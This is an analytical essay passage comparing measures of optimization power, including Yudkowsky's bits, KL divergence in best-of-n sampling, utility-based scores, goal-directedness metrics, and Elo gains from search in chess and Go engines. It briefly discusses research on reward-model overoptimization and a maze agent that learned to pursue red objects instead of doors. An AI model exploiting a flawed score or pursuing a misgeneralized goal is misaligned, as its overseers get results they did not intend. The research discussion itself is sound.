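The average score on Yudkowsky's measure is 3.92 bits. The share of outputs at least as good as the winner is 1 − *u*, so the score is the average of −log(1 − *u*). This quantity again behaves like the lifetime of a bulb, but the winner now has the largest value, so it corresponds to the last of the eight bulbs to burn out. The first bulb burns out after 1/8 of a year on average, the second after another 1/7, and so on until the last, which takes another full year. The total is 1/8 + 1/7 + … + 1/2 + 1 = 2.72 nats, or 3.92 bits.

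| Candidates | log₂ *n* | KL divergence | Average on Yudkowsky's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.28 | 2.16 |
| 8 | 3 | 1.74 | 3.92 |
| 64 | 6 | 4.58 | 6.84 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 8.52 | 10.80 |

A single random draw, with no search, averages 1.44 bits on Yudkowsky's measure, because an occasional lucky draw scores high and no draw can score below zero. Subtracting this average gives the bits added by the search itself, which is 2.48 for best-of-8. Papers that report "bits of optimization" without naming the measure are hard to compare, though for large *n* the three figures differ by at most about 2.3 bits.

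The two measures differ more deeply when the evaluator is flawed. For continuous scores, the KL divergence of best-of-*n* depends only on *n*, so choosing from 1,000 candidates moves the distribution by 8.52 bits whether the evaluator is perfect or worthless. In the bell-curve model, the average quality of the chosen candidate corresponds to 10.7 bits on a ranking by true value if the evaluator is perfect, but only 4.2 bits if the evaluator's correlation with true value is 0.5.

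KL divergence therefore measures how strongly a process has selected, regardless of whether the selection improved the results. If a model used to give a particular terrible answer once in a million attempts and now always gives it, the model has moved by about 20 bits. Because the measure doesn't depend on quality, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) can use it to study how true quality changes as a model is pushed further toward a flawed score.

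### Bits and effort

A searcher that draws candidates blindly needs 2^*k* tries on average to find a *k*-bit target, meaning one with a default probability of 1/2^*k*. Ten bits take about a thousand tries, 20 bits a million, and 40 bits a trillion, so doubling the number of tries adds only one bit. *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning*, an essay on how much it helps to think longer, describes a similar pattern for plans made of several components. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of components, so if each component adds the same benefit, the total benefit grows only with the logarithm of the time spent searching.

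With a good heuristic, the number of bits no longer indicates how many tries a search took. A lock with ten dials of ten digits each has ten billion combinations, so opening it is a 33-bit result whatever the method. Random guessing at one try per second would take about 317 years on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief can solve the dials one at a time, which takes an average of 5.5 tries per dial, or less than a minute for all ten. The owner, who remembers the combination, opens the lock on the first try.

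A network that plays a stored chess move gets the same score in bits as one that finds the move by looking ahead, so bits, like a chess rating, cannot show whether a network searches internally.

Language models provide real examples of the gap. In OpenAI's experiments on tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model's weights to raise its score, typically moved a model by about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. To move as far, best-of-*n* would need around 60,000 candidates for every response. Reinforcement learning optimizes the model during training, so each response afterward needs only one draw. OpenAI warns that nats from different methods are not equivalent. Best-of-*n* used each nat more efficiently than reinforcement learning at small divergences, but needed more computation at large ones.

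Evaluating unfinished responses also reduces the number of candidates needed. Blockwise best-of-*n* draws *n* candidates for the next stretch of text, keeps the best, and continues from there. According to Beirami and colleagues, it generally achieves a similar balance of score and divergence with a tenth as many candidates. It depends on an evaluator that can judge a partial answer, just as the thief depends on the lock's clicks.

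Critics raised the issue of effort as soon as Yudkowsky published his measure. One objected that it leaves out the number of trials and every other usual measure of an optimization process, and seems to depend mostly on the size of the space of possibilities. Another argued that a search that climbs a single hill might score the same as one that finds the highest of many peaks, even though the second seems to take more power.

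Yudkowsky replied that this was an attempt to measure effort, which he had left out on purpose. Effort depends on who is searching, because a problem that is hard for one mind may be trivial for another. He gave the example of checkers, for which programmers had recently built a provably perfect player. If easy problems didn't count, playing checkers would suddenly require no optimization power, which he clearly regarded as absurd.

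This defense of the measure seems right, but it limits what the measure can be used for. Bits are a suitable measure of what a system can bring about, but to judge how strongly it searches, one would also need to know how many candidates it considered and what it knew beforehand.

### An easy act with an enormous score

A commenter on the essay by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Both take the same small movement to press, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits because almost no possible world is as good. The commenter added that a taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, so a score may depend mostly on a person's surroundings.

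How serious this is depends on the default. If nobody would otherwise touch the buttons, the best world has a tiny default probability, so pressing its button earns an enormous score. If the default is to press a button at random, each has a probability of 1/2, so the button for the best world earns 1 bit and the taco button earns none. Under the second default, the agent gets credit only for choosing well, and the rest goes to whoever built the buttons.

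Search is a way of choosing among available options, so a random choice is the better baseline for measuring it, while doing nothing is the better baseline for measuring what an agent's presence changes. The two measurements can differ greatly. A system that compares two options one step ahead does very little search, but its 1-bit choice can have immense consequences if one of the options is a catastrophe.

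The economist Robin Hanson argued in the comments on Yudkowsky's original essay that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals, so it was unclear what distinguished them from optimization power. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't equate intelligence with raw bits in some arbitrary domain. He defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which accounts for the effort that a count of bits leaves out and also requires breadth across tasks.

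The researcher John Wentworth counts bits without a default distribution. In *How Many Bits of Optimization Can One Bit of Observation Unlock?*, he gives a system a random goal and asks how much an observer could learn about that goal from the outcome. If the system can steer the world into any of eight states, depending on its goal, the observer can learn up to 3 bits. The two buttons lead to only two outcomes, so they allow at most 1 bit, however good one of those outcomes is.

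These bits don't measure search ability either. Suppose an agent can set a million bits of the world, but only if it enters a random 50-bit password, and it gets one guess. Its influence averages about a billionth of a bit without the password and about a million bits with it. The agent gains this influence by learning one fact about its environment, and its ability to search doesn't change. The example also refutes Wentworth's conjecture that observing *N* bits of information could add at most *N* bits of optimization.

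### What the observer has to supply

Garrett Baker, another participant in the 2023 discussion, objected that the measure describes the observer's ignorance instead of the system. If bits measure surprise, learning how an agent works should make its behavior less surprising and so less optimized. Programmers who wrote an optimization algorithm and knew what result it would reach would have to conclude that it wasn't optimizing.

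Alex Altair, who was developing his own theory of optimization, replied that this misreads the measure, which uses the surprise of someone who assumes that no optimizer is present. An observer who knows about the optimizer will expect a good outcome, but that doesn't change how unlikely the outcome would have been without it. Baker was not persuaded, and compared this to defining an atom by how well the hypothesis "an atom is happening" predicts the world. Altair answered that bits measure optimization without defining it, just as length can tell us how much of an object there is without defining what an object is. He defines optimization as the movement of a system's state up a ranking.

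Another reply used the example of a robot that tidies rooms. Suppose we think a room has only a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot. If the robot tidies it, the score is 11 bits. Learning more about the robot doesn't change the score, but learning more about the room might even raise it, because greater confidence that the room would have stayed untidy lowers the default probability. A controlled experiment could avoid relying on beliefs altogether, by leaving the same messy room once with the robot and once without it.

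The experiment answers Baker's objection wherever researchers can run it many times. They can do this with chess engines, language models and mazes, by replacing the system with a random chooser and recording what happens, but not with one-off events in the wider world. In *Bridging Expected Utility Maximization and Optimization*, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) found it hard in some cases to specify what the probabilities would be without the agent. They are also more willing than Altair to accept that the measure depends on a point of view, because they think all probability does.

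The observer has to supply the ranking as well as the default, and a ranking chosen afterward can make anything look powerful. If an observer flips a coin 30 times and then declares the resulting sequence to be the goal, the coin scores 30 bits. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of a rock, which counts as a perfect maximizer if it is assigned a top preference for staying where it is. Yudkowsky guards against this by requiring that describing a system by its goal and its power shorten the overall description of its behavior. The coin example fails this requirement because naming a random sequence of 30 flips as the goal takes as many bits as listing the flips.

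The problem matters in practice for trained networks because their goals may differ from those of the people measuring them. Suppose the agent that learned to pursue red things instead of doors is in a maze with 16 equally likely stopping places, one of which is a blue door and another a red object. If it reliably reaches the red object, it scores 4 bits when the stopping places are ranked by redness and 0 when they are ranked by whether they are doors. Anyone who measured it by the training objective would conclude that it was weak at search.

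Even with a sound ranking and default, a high score isn't by itself strong evidence that an optimizer was at work. Yudkowsky had suggested that bits are a direct input to such judgments. A commenter pointed out that the judgment also depends on how likely the result would be with an optimizer present. Suppose we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces something that good only once in 1,024 attempts.

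### Measuring the problem instead

Since bits record the result and leave out the work, one might try to measure how much work a problem demands. Alpcan, Everitt and Hutter (2014), in *Can We Measure the Difficulty of an Optimization Problem?*, define difficulty by considering every computer program that solves the problem and taking the smallest value of

length of the program in bits + log₂(number of steps it runs).

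In this sum, knowledge and search are interchangeable. Suppose a problem has about a million candidate solutions. A short program that checks them all needs about a million steps, which adds 20 bits. A program that already contains the answer needs hardly any steps, but specifying one candidate in a million typically takes 20 bits of code. The two totals are roughly the same.

A program could print the right answer without any justification, so the definition requires a proof that the answer is correct, in a form that another program can check quickly. One example is to find the value of *x* between −1 and 1 that makes 3*x*² + *x* as large as possible, to within 0.001. Checking every candidate takes about 2,000 evaluations, or 11 bits of running time. A proof of ten short lines uses a little calculus to show that the maximum must lie at −1, −1/6 or 1, then compares those three to get *x*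 = 1.

Alpcan and colleagues proved that a problem's difficulty is at most the logarithm of the number of candidates plus the difficulty of listing them, up to a constant. The two-button problem is therefore easy by this standard if it is easy to prove what each button does. The value of the best world doesn't affect the difficulty, because the program searches over buttons, not worlds.

The definition covers only problems whose objective the solver knows, and it leaves out how much hardware a program uses, so a thousand processors working in parallel count as no more than one. Alpcan and colleagues also left open how to estimate difficulty in practice. Without an estimate, nobody can use the definition to work out how much of a chess network's result came from search and how much from answers stored in its weights.

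## Measuring search power by improvement in outcomes

Yudkowsky's measure doesn't account for how much better one outcome is than the next. Finding the driver's 30-minute route scores 3.17 bits. It would score the same if roadworks slowed that route to 44 minutes, only a minute faster than the next best.

An alternative is to measure the improvement itself. A random choice among the nine routes takes 51.1 minutes on average, so the 30-minute trip is an improvement of 21.1 minutes. With the roadworks, the improvement shrinks to 8.7 minutes.

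Minutes can't be used to compare a driver with a chess program, and converting everything to utility doesn't solve the problem. Utilities are numbers that describe someone's choices between gambles. If a driver has no preference between a guaranteed 45-minute trip and an even chance of 30 or 60 minutes, the utility of 45 minutes is halfway between the other two. Such choices determine the relative sizes of utility differences, but the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling every utility therefore doubles the measured improvement, even though the preferences are the same.

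MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, looked for a score that reflects the size of improvements without depending on an arbitrary unit. In one attempt, they replaced the share of default probability in Yudkowsky's formula with a share of default utility, measured from the worst outcome. The nine routes together save 125 minutes compared with the 65-minute one, and the best route accounts for 35 of these, or 28%, which gives 1.84 bits. However, adding a terrible outcome that can never happen moves the score closer to Yudkowsky's, although they write that it can make the score arbitrarily low. With an imaginary route of 10,000 minutes, the differences among the real routes hardly matter, and the score returns to Yudkowsky's 3.17 bits.

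### Six requirements and what they leave

They then asked which scores are possible at all. A score may depend on the default distribution, on the distribution of outcomes that the optimizer brings about, and on the utilities. They list six formal requirements:

- Small changes in these inputs change the score only slightly.
- Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
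- Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
- The score is zero if expected utility is the same as under the default.
- Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
- If a coin flip or other lottery decides between two results, its score is the weighted average of their scores.

A seventh, informal requirement is that the measure be "interesting and not weird". Above all, it should not be expected utility under another name.

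The six formal requirements leave almost nothing else. Because of the averaging rule, anyone can compute the score by scoring each outcome separately and taking the average. The outcome scores then behave like utilities themselves, and they rank all gambles in the same order as the original utilities, because higher expected utility always means a higher score. By a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two sets of utilities that rank all gambles alike can differ only in their zero point and unit. The default has to score zero, which settles the zero point. The score must therefore be

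(expected utility achieved − expected utility by default) / unit,

where the unit may depend on the default and the utilities but not on what the optimizer did.

Improvement can be measured in many possible units. Dividing the improvement by the gap between the best and worst routes, 35 minutes, gives the driver's 30-minute trip a score of 0.60. Dividing by the standard deviation of the nine times gives 2.25. The bell-curve formula for best-of-*n*, ρ × *m*(*n*), already measures search in standard deviations. In 2012 Alex Altair proposed dividing by the default expected utility, which amounts to a percentage improvement. That violates the rule about adding a constant, because the driver saves 41% of an average trip but only 19% if the trip includes an hour on the road before the junction.

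The result doesn't rule out a good measure. A unit that depends subtly on the default might still be informative, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel call their result only moderately strong evidence against finding one. The result also has a small technical gap. Shrinking all utilities toward zero must leave the score unchanged, but when they reach zero, every outcome is equally good and the score has to be zero. So the requirement about small changes can hold only for someone who isn't completely indifferent.

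Some of the requirements are also open to dispute. A driver who works out an intricate route through back streets scores zero if it takes as long as the average trip, because the score reflects how desirable the result is, not how hard it was to find. The list has no rule for combining tasks, which MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider the most interesting direction for further work. Scores in bits can be added across independent tasks, but scores in standard deviations can't. A searcher that improves two independent and equally variable tasks by one standard deviation each improves their total by only 1.41 standard deviations, because the total varies more than either task does.

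### A gamble that beats a better plan

Yudkowsky's measure is an average over outcomes, so it satisfies the averaging rule, but it violates the rule that higher expected utility means a higher score. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel show this with three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4. One plan gets 3 for certain, while another gets 0 or 4 with equal probability. The second plan scores higher, even though its expected utility is 2 and the first plan's is 3.

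| | Expected utility | Average on Yudkowsky's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Middle outcome for certain | 3 | 0.58 bits |
| Even chance of worst or best | 2 | 0.79 bits |
| Default | 2.33 | 0.72 bits |

The gamble has the lowest expected utility of the three, below even a random choice, but the highest score. Averaging bits treats them as utilities. The outcomes then have values of 0, 0.58 and 1.58 instead of 0, 3 and 4, so the middle one is closer to the worst than to the best.

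A ranking of outcomes doesn't determine whether a guaranteed second-best outcome is better than an even chance of the best or third-best. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, an essay from 2024, argues that any comparison of agents in an uncertain world therefore needs a numerical value for each outcome. Bits are one way to get such values from a ranking, but then finding the best optimizer just means maximizing expected reward, with bits as the reward.

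### The least disturbance that would do as well

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher who works on the theory of agents, suggested giving up the averaging rule. His measure scores an agent by the smallest change to the default distribution, measured as a KL divergence, that would achieve at least the same expected utility as the agent does. An agent that rearranges the world but leaves expected utility unchanged scores zero, because the default already does as well. If the agent lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the smallest change to the resulting distribution that would restore the default's expected utility.

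In the example with utilities 0, 3 and 4, getting the middle outcome for certain gives an expected utility of 3. The smallest change in probabilities that gives the same expected utility is from 1/3 each to 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, a divergence of 0.14 bits. The gamble scores −0.02 bits, so the two plans are now in the right order. The score also depends on the size of utility differences. The next table shows the score for getting the middle outcome for certain as its utility varies, with the worst outcome fixed at 0 and the best at 4.

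| Value of middle outcome | Gain in standard deviations | Yudkowsky's measure | Garrabrant's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.39 | 0.58 bits | −0.36 bits |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.58 bits | 0.14 bits |
| 3.9 | 0.68 | 0.58 bits | 1.12 bits |

Without the averaging rule, a plan's score can no longer be computed by combining scores for its individual outcomes. Suppose the default chance of success is 50%. A plan that raises it to 90% scores 0.74 bits, and doing nothing scores 0. Flipping a fair coin to choose between the two gives a 70% chance of success, which scores 0.13 bits rather than the average of 0.37.

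KL divergence also depends on which distribution comes first. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel write Garrabrant's formula with the average taken over the default, the reverse of the order used for best-of-*n*. Making the best outcome certain therefore scores infinitely many bits, even if it is only slightly better than the rest. With the best-of-*n* order, the driver who always finds the best of nine routes would again score 3.17 bits, with or without the roadworks. In both versions, the size of an improvement affects the score only below the maximum.

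### Utility as description length

Another attempt to give utility a unit comes from data compression. An efficient code uses short descriptions for likely states and long ones for unlikely states, and a state with probability *P* takes −log₂ *P* bits. Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, uses this to turn any utility function *u* into a code. Give each state *x* the probability

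*P*(*x*) = 2^(α*u*(*x*)) / *Z*,

where α is any positive number and *Z* makes the probabilities sum to one. Describing *x* then takes log₂ *Z* − α*u*(*x*) bits. Since log₂ *Z* is the same for every state, raising expected utility by one unit shortens the average description by α bits. Maximizing expected utility and making the world cheap to describe in this code are therefore the same task.

With utilities 0, 3 and 4 and α = 1, describing the outcomes takes 4.64, 1.64 and 0.64 bits respectively. The certain middle outcome takes 1.64 bits, and an even gamble between the other two takes 2.64 on average, so the better plan saves one bit. With α = 10 it saves ten. Wentworth points out that α can be chosen freely. Maximizing utility is therefore exactly equivalent to minimizing description length, but the number of bits saved is still an arbitrary measure of search power because it depends on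 the choice of α.

A commenter called localdeity raised a different objection. Suppose the world has 2^100 possible states, and someone hates a quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Getting what they want narrows the possibilities from 100 bits to 99.58, a reduction of only 0.42 bits, however much they hate the bad states. Wentworth welcomed this result because such a person is easy to satisfy, and because compression has an absolute size and utility differences do not. But the 0.42 bits come from counting states, as in Yudkowsky's measure. In Wentworth's own code, moving from a random state to a liked one saves α/4 bits, which can be any positive number.

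Localdeity also made the same point about effort as Yudkowsky's early critics. Filling the top row of a wall of cubbyholes with heavy rocks involves as much compression as filling the bottom row but takes more work. Wentworth answered that lifting the rocks uses energy that could have improved other parts of the world, so a full count would include that loss. This seems reasonable in principle, but it makes the measurement depend on the whole world instead of the task.

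### Recovery from disturbances

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* proposes criteria that don't require a default distribution. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from any of a broad range of starting states into a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed along the way. These criteria mainly concern whether the system recovers from disturbances, whereas Yudkowsky's measure is based on how improbable the final state is.

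One example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by adjusting an estimate *x* in small steps that reduce (*x*² − 2)². If someone overwrites the estimate mid-run, the following steps correct it, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer. The range of starting points that lead to √2 is narrower than Flint's description of it as every number the computer can represent. With the step size in the essay, a start at −1 leads to −√2, and from any start above about 22.4 the program overshoots by more at every step.

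Such limits allow systems to be compared by degree. A ball in a valley rolls to the bottom from many starting points and recovers from a push, but a barrier on the slope stops it. With a robot programmed to bring the ball to the bottom, the system can overcome the barrier too. Flint describes the difference as "a continuous gradient of increasing robustness to perturbations". A bottle cap isn't on this scale, because it only keeps water where it already was and doesn't bring back a spilled drop. A tree ranks high because it can regrow after someone cuts it off at the base of the trunk.

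Flint's criteria don't combine into a single number. The robot makes the system robust against barriers, but one flipped bit in its memory could make it carry the ball to the top instead, and the definition doesn't specify how to weigh barriers against flipped bits. The essay also doesn't specify how small the target set must be compared with the range of starting points. The criteria don't isolate search either, because the ball and the tree recover from disturbances without comparing any options.

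### Goal-directedness as prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behavior. For each level of expected utility a system could reach, they find the most random behavior that reaches it, so that they assume nothing about the system except the goal and its competence. In a single decision, each action's probability is then proportional to *e*^(β × expected utility), where a higher β means greater competence. They pick the β that best predicts what the system does. Their score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is the average log-probability that this prediction gives to the system's actions, minus the log-probability under random choice.

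In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does scores 0.69 nats, or one bit. Doubling the utility of cheese halves the best-fitting β and leaves the score unchanged. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions and the number of options at each, because more choices give more evidence of a goal.

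For a single decision, the score equals the smallest KL divergence from random behavior needed to reach the same expected utility. It is therefore close to Garrabrant's measure with random choice as the default, but with the order of the two distributions reversed. The score also doesn't distinguish pursuing an outcome from avoiding it, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 nats too.

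MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a goal while wind pushed it toward a cliff. The score fell toward zero as they made more of the agent's actions random. It also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, because more kinds of behavior then did well, which made success weaker evidence of a goal. When they instead used the method to find the goal that best explained the agent's behavior, the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted this better than the enlarged one.

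*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) centers its critique on this dependence on how the goal is described. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. The paper also gives an example of two mice that react to each other, where the calculation quickly becomes intractable. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness isn't an objective quantity and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. They are right about fit, but that doesn't make the score arbitrary. Once researchers have specified the goal, the actions and the environment, anyone who repeats the calculation should get the same number, just as with bits and a stated default.

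Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, represent optimizing power with a parameter, *k*, without trying to give it a natural unit. At *k* = 0, the default distribution is unchanged. As *k* rises, the expected value of the target never falls, and as *k* grows without limit, nearly all the probability moves to the highest-valued outcomes. One example multiplies each default probability by *e*^(*k* × value) and rescales the results to sum to one. With equally likely outcomes worth 0, 3 and 4, the best outcome becomes 72% likely at *k* = 1 and 88% likely at *k* = 2. Another optimizer that fits the definition always picks the best outcome at any *k* above zero. *k* can therefore rank the strengths of a single optimizer but can't be used to compare different optimizers. Cross and colleagues don't need such a comparison, because their theorems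 concern what happens to human values as *k* grows without limit.

### Doing as well as one can

A poor score may reflect weak ability or a failure to use the ability that is there. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with the formula

(actual result − random result) / (best result possible with the system's own abilities − random result).

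This measure divides an improvement in expected utility by a unit, as in the impossibility result, but the unit comes from the system under test. A weak system therefore scores 1 if it does everything it can.

They tested eight language models in March and April 2025 on tasks with three to five simulated blocks. In one task, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. To estimate what each model could achieve, they separately tested how many arrangements it could think of, how accurately it judged a tower's height, and how reliably it picked the best arrangement. The first two tests correspond to breadth and heuristic quality, so the denominator in effect predicts how well a search with the model's own breadth and evaluator would do.

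Most models performed below their own abilities. When they had to measure blocks with a noisy instrument as part of a larger task, they often took too few measurements, although they could estimate heights well when that was the whole task. Prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. These results are for models from early 2025, but the method also applies to newer ones. It can show that a system isn't using its ability to search, but the ratio doesn't measure how strong that ability is.

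### The same results without search

All these scores, like a count of bits, depend only on what a system does or what happens as a result. A lookup table that lists a deep searcher's move for every situation in a finite task therefore gets the same score as the searcher on every measure. It also recovers equally well from any disturbance that leads to a situation in the table. Flint's test can distinguish the two only if a disturbance, such as the opening of a new road that a driver relying on last year's habits would ignore, leads to a situation outside the table.

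The size of a system provides some evidence about whether it searches. A small program that does well in more situations than it could store must be computing something, but it need not be searching. In Nim, two players take turns removing objects from piles, and the one who takes the last object wins. A short formula using the pile sizes gives a winning move whenever there is one, for any number of piles, without considering what the opponent might do next.

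Under stronger assumptions, a theorem might connect a system's results to search inside it. In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Thomas Kwa described the goal as a proof that any system able to steer distant parts of the world into a small set of states very probably contains a model of the world and a search process. Wentworth had not proved this, and Kwa offered $5,000 to whoever proved it first.

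Without such a theorem, researchers have to look inside the system as well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's moves through a grid with the best possible moves and trained small classifiers to read its internal states. The classifiers recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long, neither of which was visible in the moves.

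## Playing strength when search is varied or inferred

When an ordinary program does the searching, researchers can make it search deeper or more widely without changing its evaluator, then measure how much better it plays. They can't do this to a person, or to a network that searches internally, so they have to infer the search from behavior. Nearly all experiments of both kinds use games, and many report results on the Elo scale.

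### The Elo scale

The Elo system gives every player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result of a match. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means an expected score of 64%, 200 points means 76%, and 400 points means 91%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten.

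The zero point of a rating scale is arbitrary, so ratings are comparable only among players who compete with one another. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2895 on Lichess against humans but only 2299 against other programs. They suggest that humans often resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win, that programs punish its tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable. The gap of almost 600 points is about what a chess engine used to gain from three extra steps of lookahead, so comparing ratings from different pools is useless for measuring search.

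Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This fails in rock-paper-scissors, where ratings carry no information (Jones, 2021, *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*).

### Chess engines at successive depths

In 1982 Ken Thompson had Belle, then the world computer chess champion, play against itself with one side searching one ply (one move by one player) deeper. Both sides used the same evaluator, so the result measured how much the extra ply improved play. Other programmers repeated the experiment, and *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collected the results.

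| Program | Year | Depths in plies | Elo gain per ply | Games per match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | 3–8 | 246 | 20 |
| Belle | 1983 | 4–9 | 217 | 20 |
| Hitech | 1990 | 4–9 | 195 | 16 |
| Lotech | 1990 | 4–9 | 232 | 16 |
| Phoenix | 1996 | 4–9 | 228 | 20 |
| The Turk | 1997 | 3–9 | 200 | 80 |

Belle's strength rose nearly linearly with search depth, although almost everyone had expected each extra ply to help less than the one before. Each ply multiplies the number of positions to search, so even a constant gain per ply is modest relative to the added computation.

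Lotech was Hitech with some of its chess knowledge removed. Its larger gain would fit the idea that search helps a program more when its evaluator is poor, but 16 games per match are too few to establish that. Heinz showed that none of these experiments could measure the gains with any confidence, and he estimated that each match needed at least 1,000 games. For example, if the deeper version scores 75% over 20 games, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 20), or about 10 percentage points, so its true advantage could be anywhere from about 40 to 480 Elo points.

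He therefore ran matches of that size with Fritz 6, a leading commercial engine, at depths from 5 to 12 plies. This time the results showed diminishing returns, with 95% confidence. Over 24,000 games in total, the average gain from one more ply halved, from 169 Elo points at 6 plies to 84 at 12, which lowered the deeper version's expected score from 73% to 62%. As depth increased, the deeper version won fewer games and drew more, but it did not lose more often.

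Other tests counted how often searching one ply deeper changed a program's choice of move. The engine Crafty changed its choice in around 15–17% of positions at depths from 9 to 14 plies, and Heinz's own program still did so in about 15% of positions at 16 plies. The new moves are presumably smaller and smaller improvements, although these tests used different programs from Fritz.

Heinz points out that "fixed depth" in a practical engine limits only the main search. The engine still follows forcing lines past the limit and abandons unpromising ones earlier, so a 12-ply search follows different lines to different depths.

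The more recent *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) varied both depth and breadth in 100-game matches between a small chess model and Stockfish set to different rated levels. The model scored 46% against the 1600 level when it searched two steps deep with a width of one. With a third step, it scored 46% against the 1800 level. Increasing the width of the two-step search from one to three helped more, and the model scored 58% against the 1950 level. At depth three and width five, it scored 52% against the 2200 level.

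The gains are probably real, but their size in Elo points is doubtful. With the narrowest two-step search, the model scored 52% against the 1350 level and 46% against the 1600 level. Under the Elo formula, its score should have fallen to about 20% against an opponent 250 points stronger.

### The same network with and without search

The largest effect of external search comes from Go. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Like Leela, it combines Monte Carlo tree search with a network that gives each move a probability and estimates who will win. With five seconds per move, the full program reached an Elo rating of 5,185. When the researchers removed the search and played the network's most probable move, the rating fell to 3,055.

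Under the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means odds of about 200,000 to one. Nobody could check these odds by direct play, and they depend on the formula holding across a chain of opponents of intermediate strength. The two players also differed in more than search, because the one without search ignored the network's estimates of who was winning.

Ruoss and colleagues tested move probabilities and value estimates separately in two chess systems, Leela and AlphaZero, the latter a successor to AlphaGo Zero. One version played the most probable move. Another used only the value estimates, comparing the positions that the legal moves lead to, which amounts to a search one step deep. A third ran 400 simulations of tree search per move.

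| System | Most probable move | Value estimates only | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Comparing all the moves one step ahead added 215 points to AlphaZero's rating and 126 to Leela's, and tree search added another 478 and 440, respectively. Leela without search was 300 points stronger than AlphaZero looking one step ahead and only 178 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network can make up for much of the missing search. Similarly, in Go, AlphaGo Zero's network without search was only 89 points below the complete AlphaGo program that beat the European champion in 2015, which ran a tree search on 176 graphics processors.

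Playing strength also depends on how a search divides its time. Ruoss and colleagues ran Stockfish in two ways that took about the same total time. One searched each legal move separately for 50 milliseconds, and the other let the engine divide 1.5 seconds among the moves. Searching about 30 moves equally wastes most of the time on bad ones, and the second method was 224 points stronger.

Their own networks had no tree search, and improving the heuristic alone made them much stronger. Going from 9 million to 270 million weights raised the tournament rating from 2025 to 2299. The largest network solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, against 95.6% for AlphaZero with 400 simulations. In full games it was still rated 171 points below AlphaZero, so systems with similar puzzle scores can differ in playing strength.

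Some of that difference may come from finishing won games. Training gave a forced win in three moves and a forced win in five the same value, 100%, so the network could switch between winning plans without completing any. Ruoss and colleagues fixed this by consulting Stockfish whenever the network gave all of its top five moves at least a 99% chance of winning. The grandmaster-level rating therefore includes a little help from Stockfish's search in positions where one step of lookahead was not enough.

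They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. Accuracy on puzzles was 54.7% with two layers, 40.5% with four, 79.5% with eight and 81.3% with 16, and 32 layers brought no further gain. The overall rise fits internal search, which would need layers to carry out successive steps, but it also fits any other computation that takes several steps.

We can't assume that search inside a network would add as much playing strength as tree search adds to AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero's search program applies the rules of Go perfectly, stores every position it has visited, and can run longer when it has more time. A network searching within a single forward pass would have to predict the results of moves using its weights and finish within a fixed number of layers.

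### Exchanging training for search

Jones measured how much search a better-trained network can replace. He used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombus-shaped board and the first to connect their two sides wins. The rules are simple, and the difficulty changes with the size of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks with the AlphaZero method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and set the rating of perfect play to zero.

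During training, every search covered 64 positions. Jones then took snapshots of the networks trained on the 9×9 board and had them play with searches of 1 to 512 positions. Each snapshot's strength rose along an S-shaped curve as the search grew. Across snapshots, ten times more computation in training replaced about 15 times more search during play at the same strength. A network that searches 225 positions per move would therefore be matched by one that had 100 times the training and searches a single position, which is the minimum.

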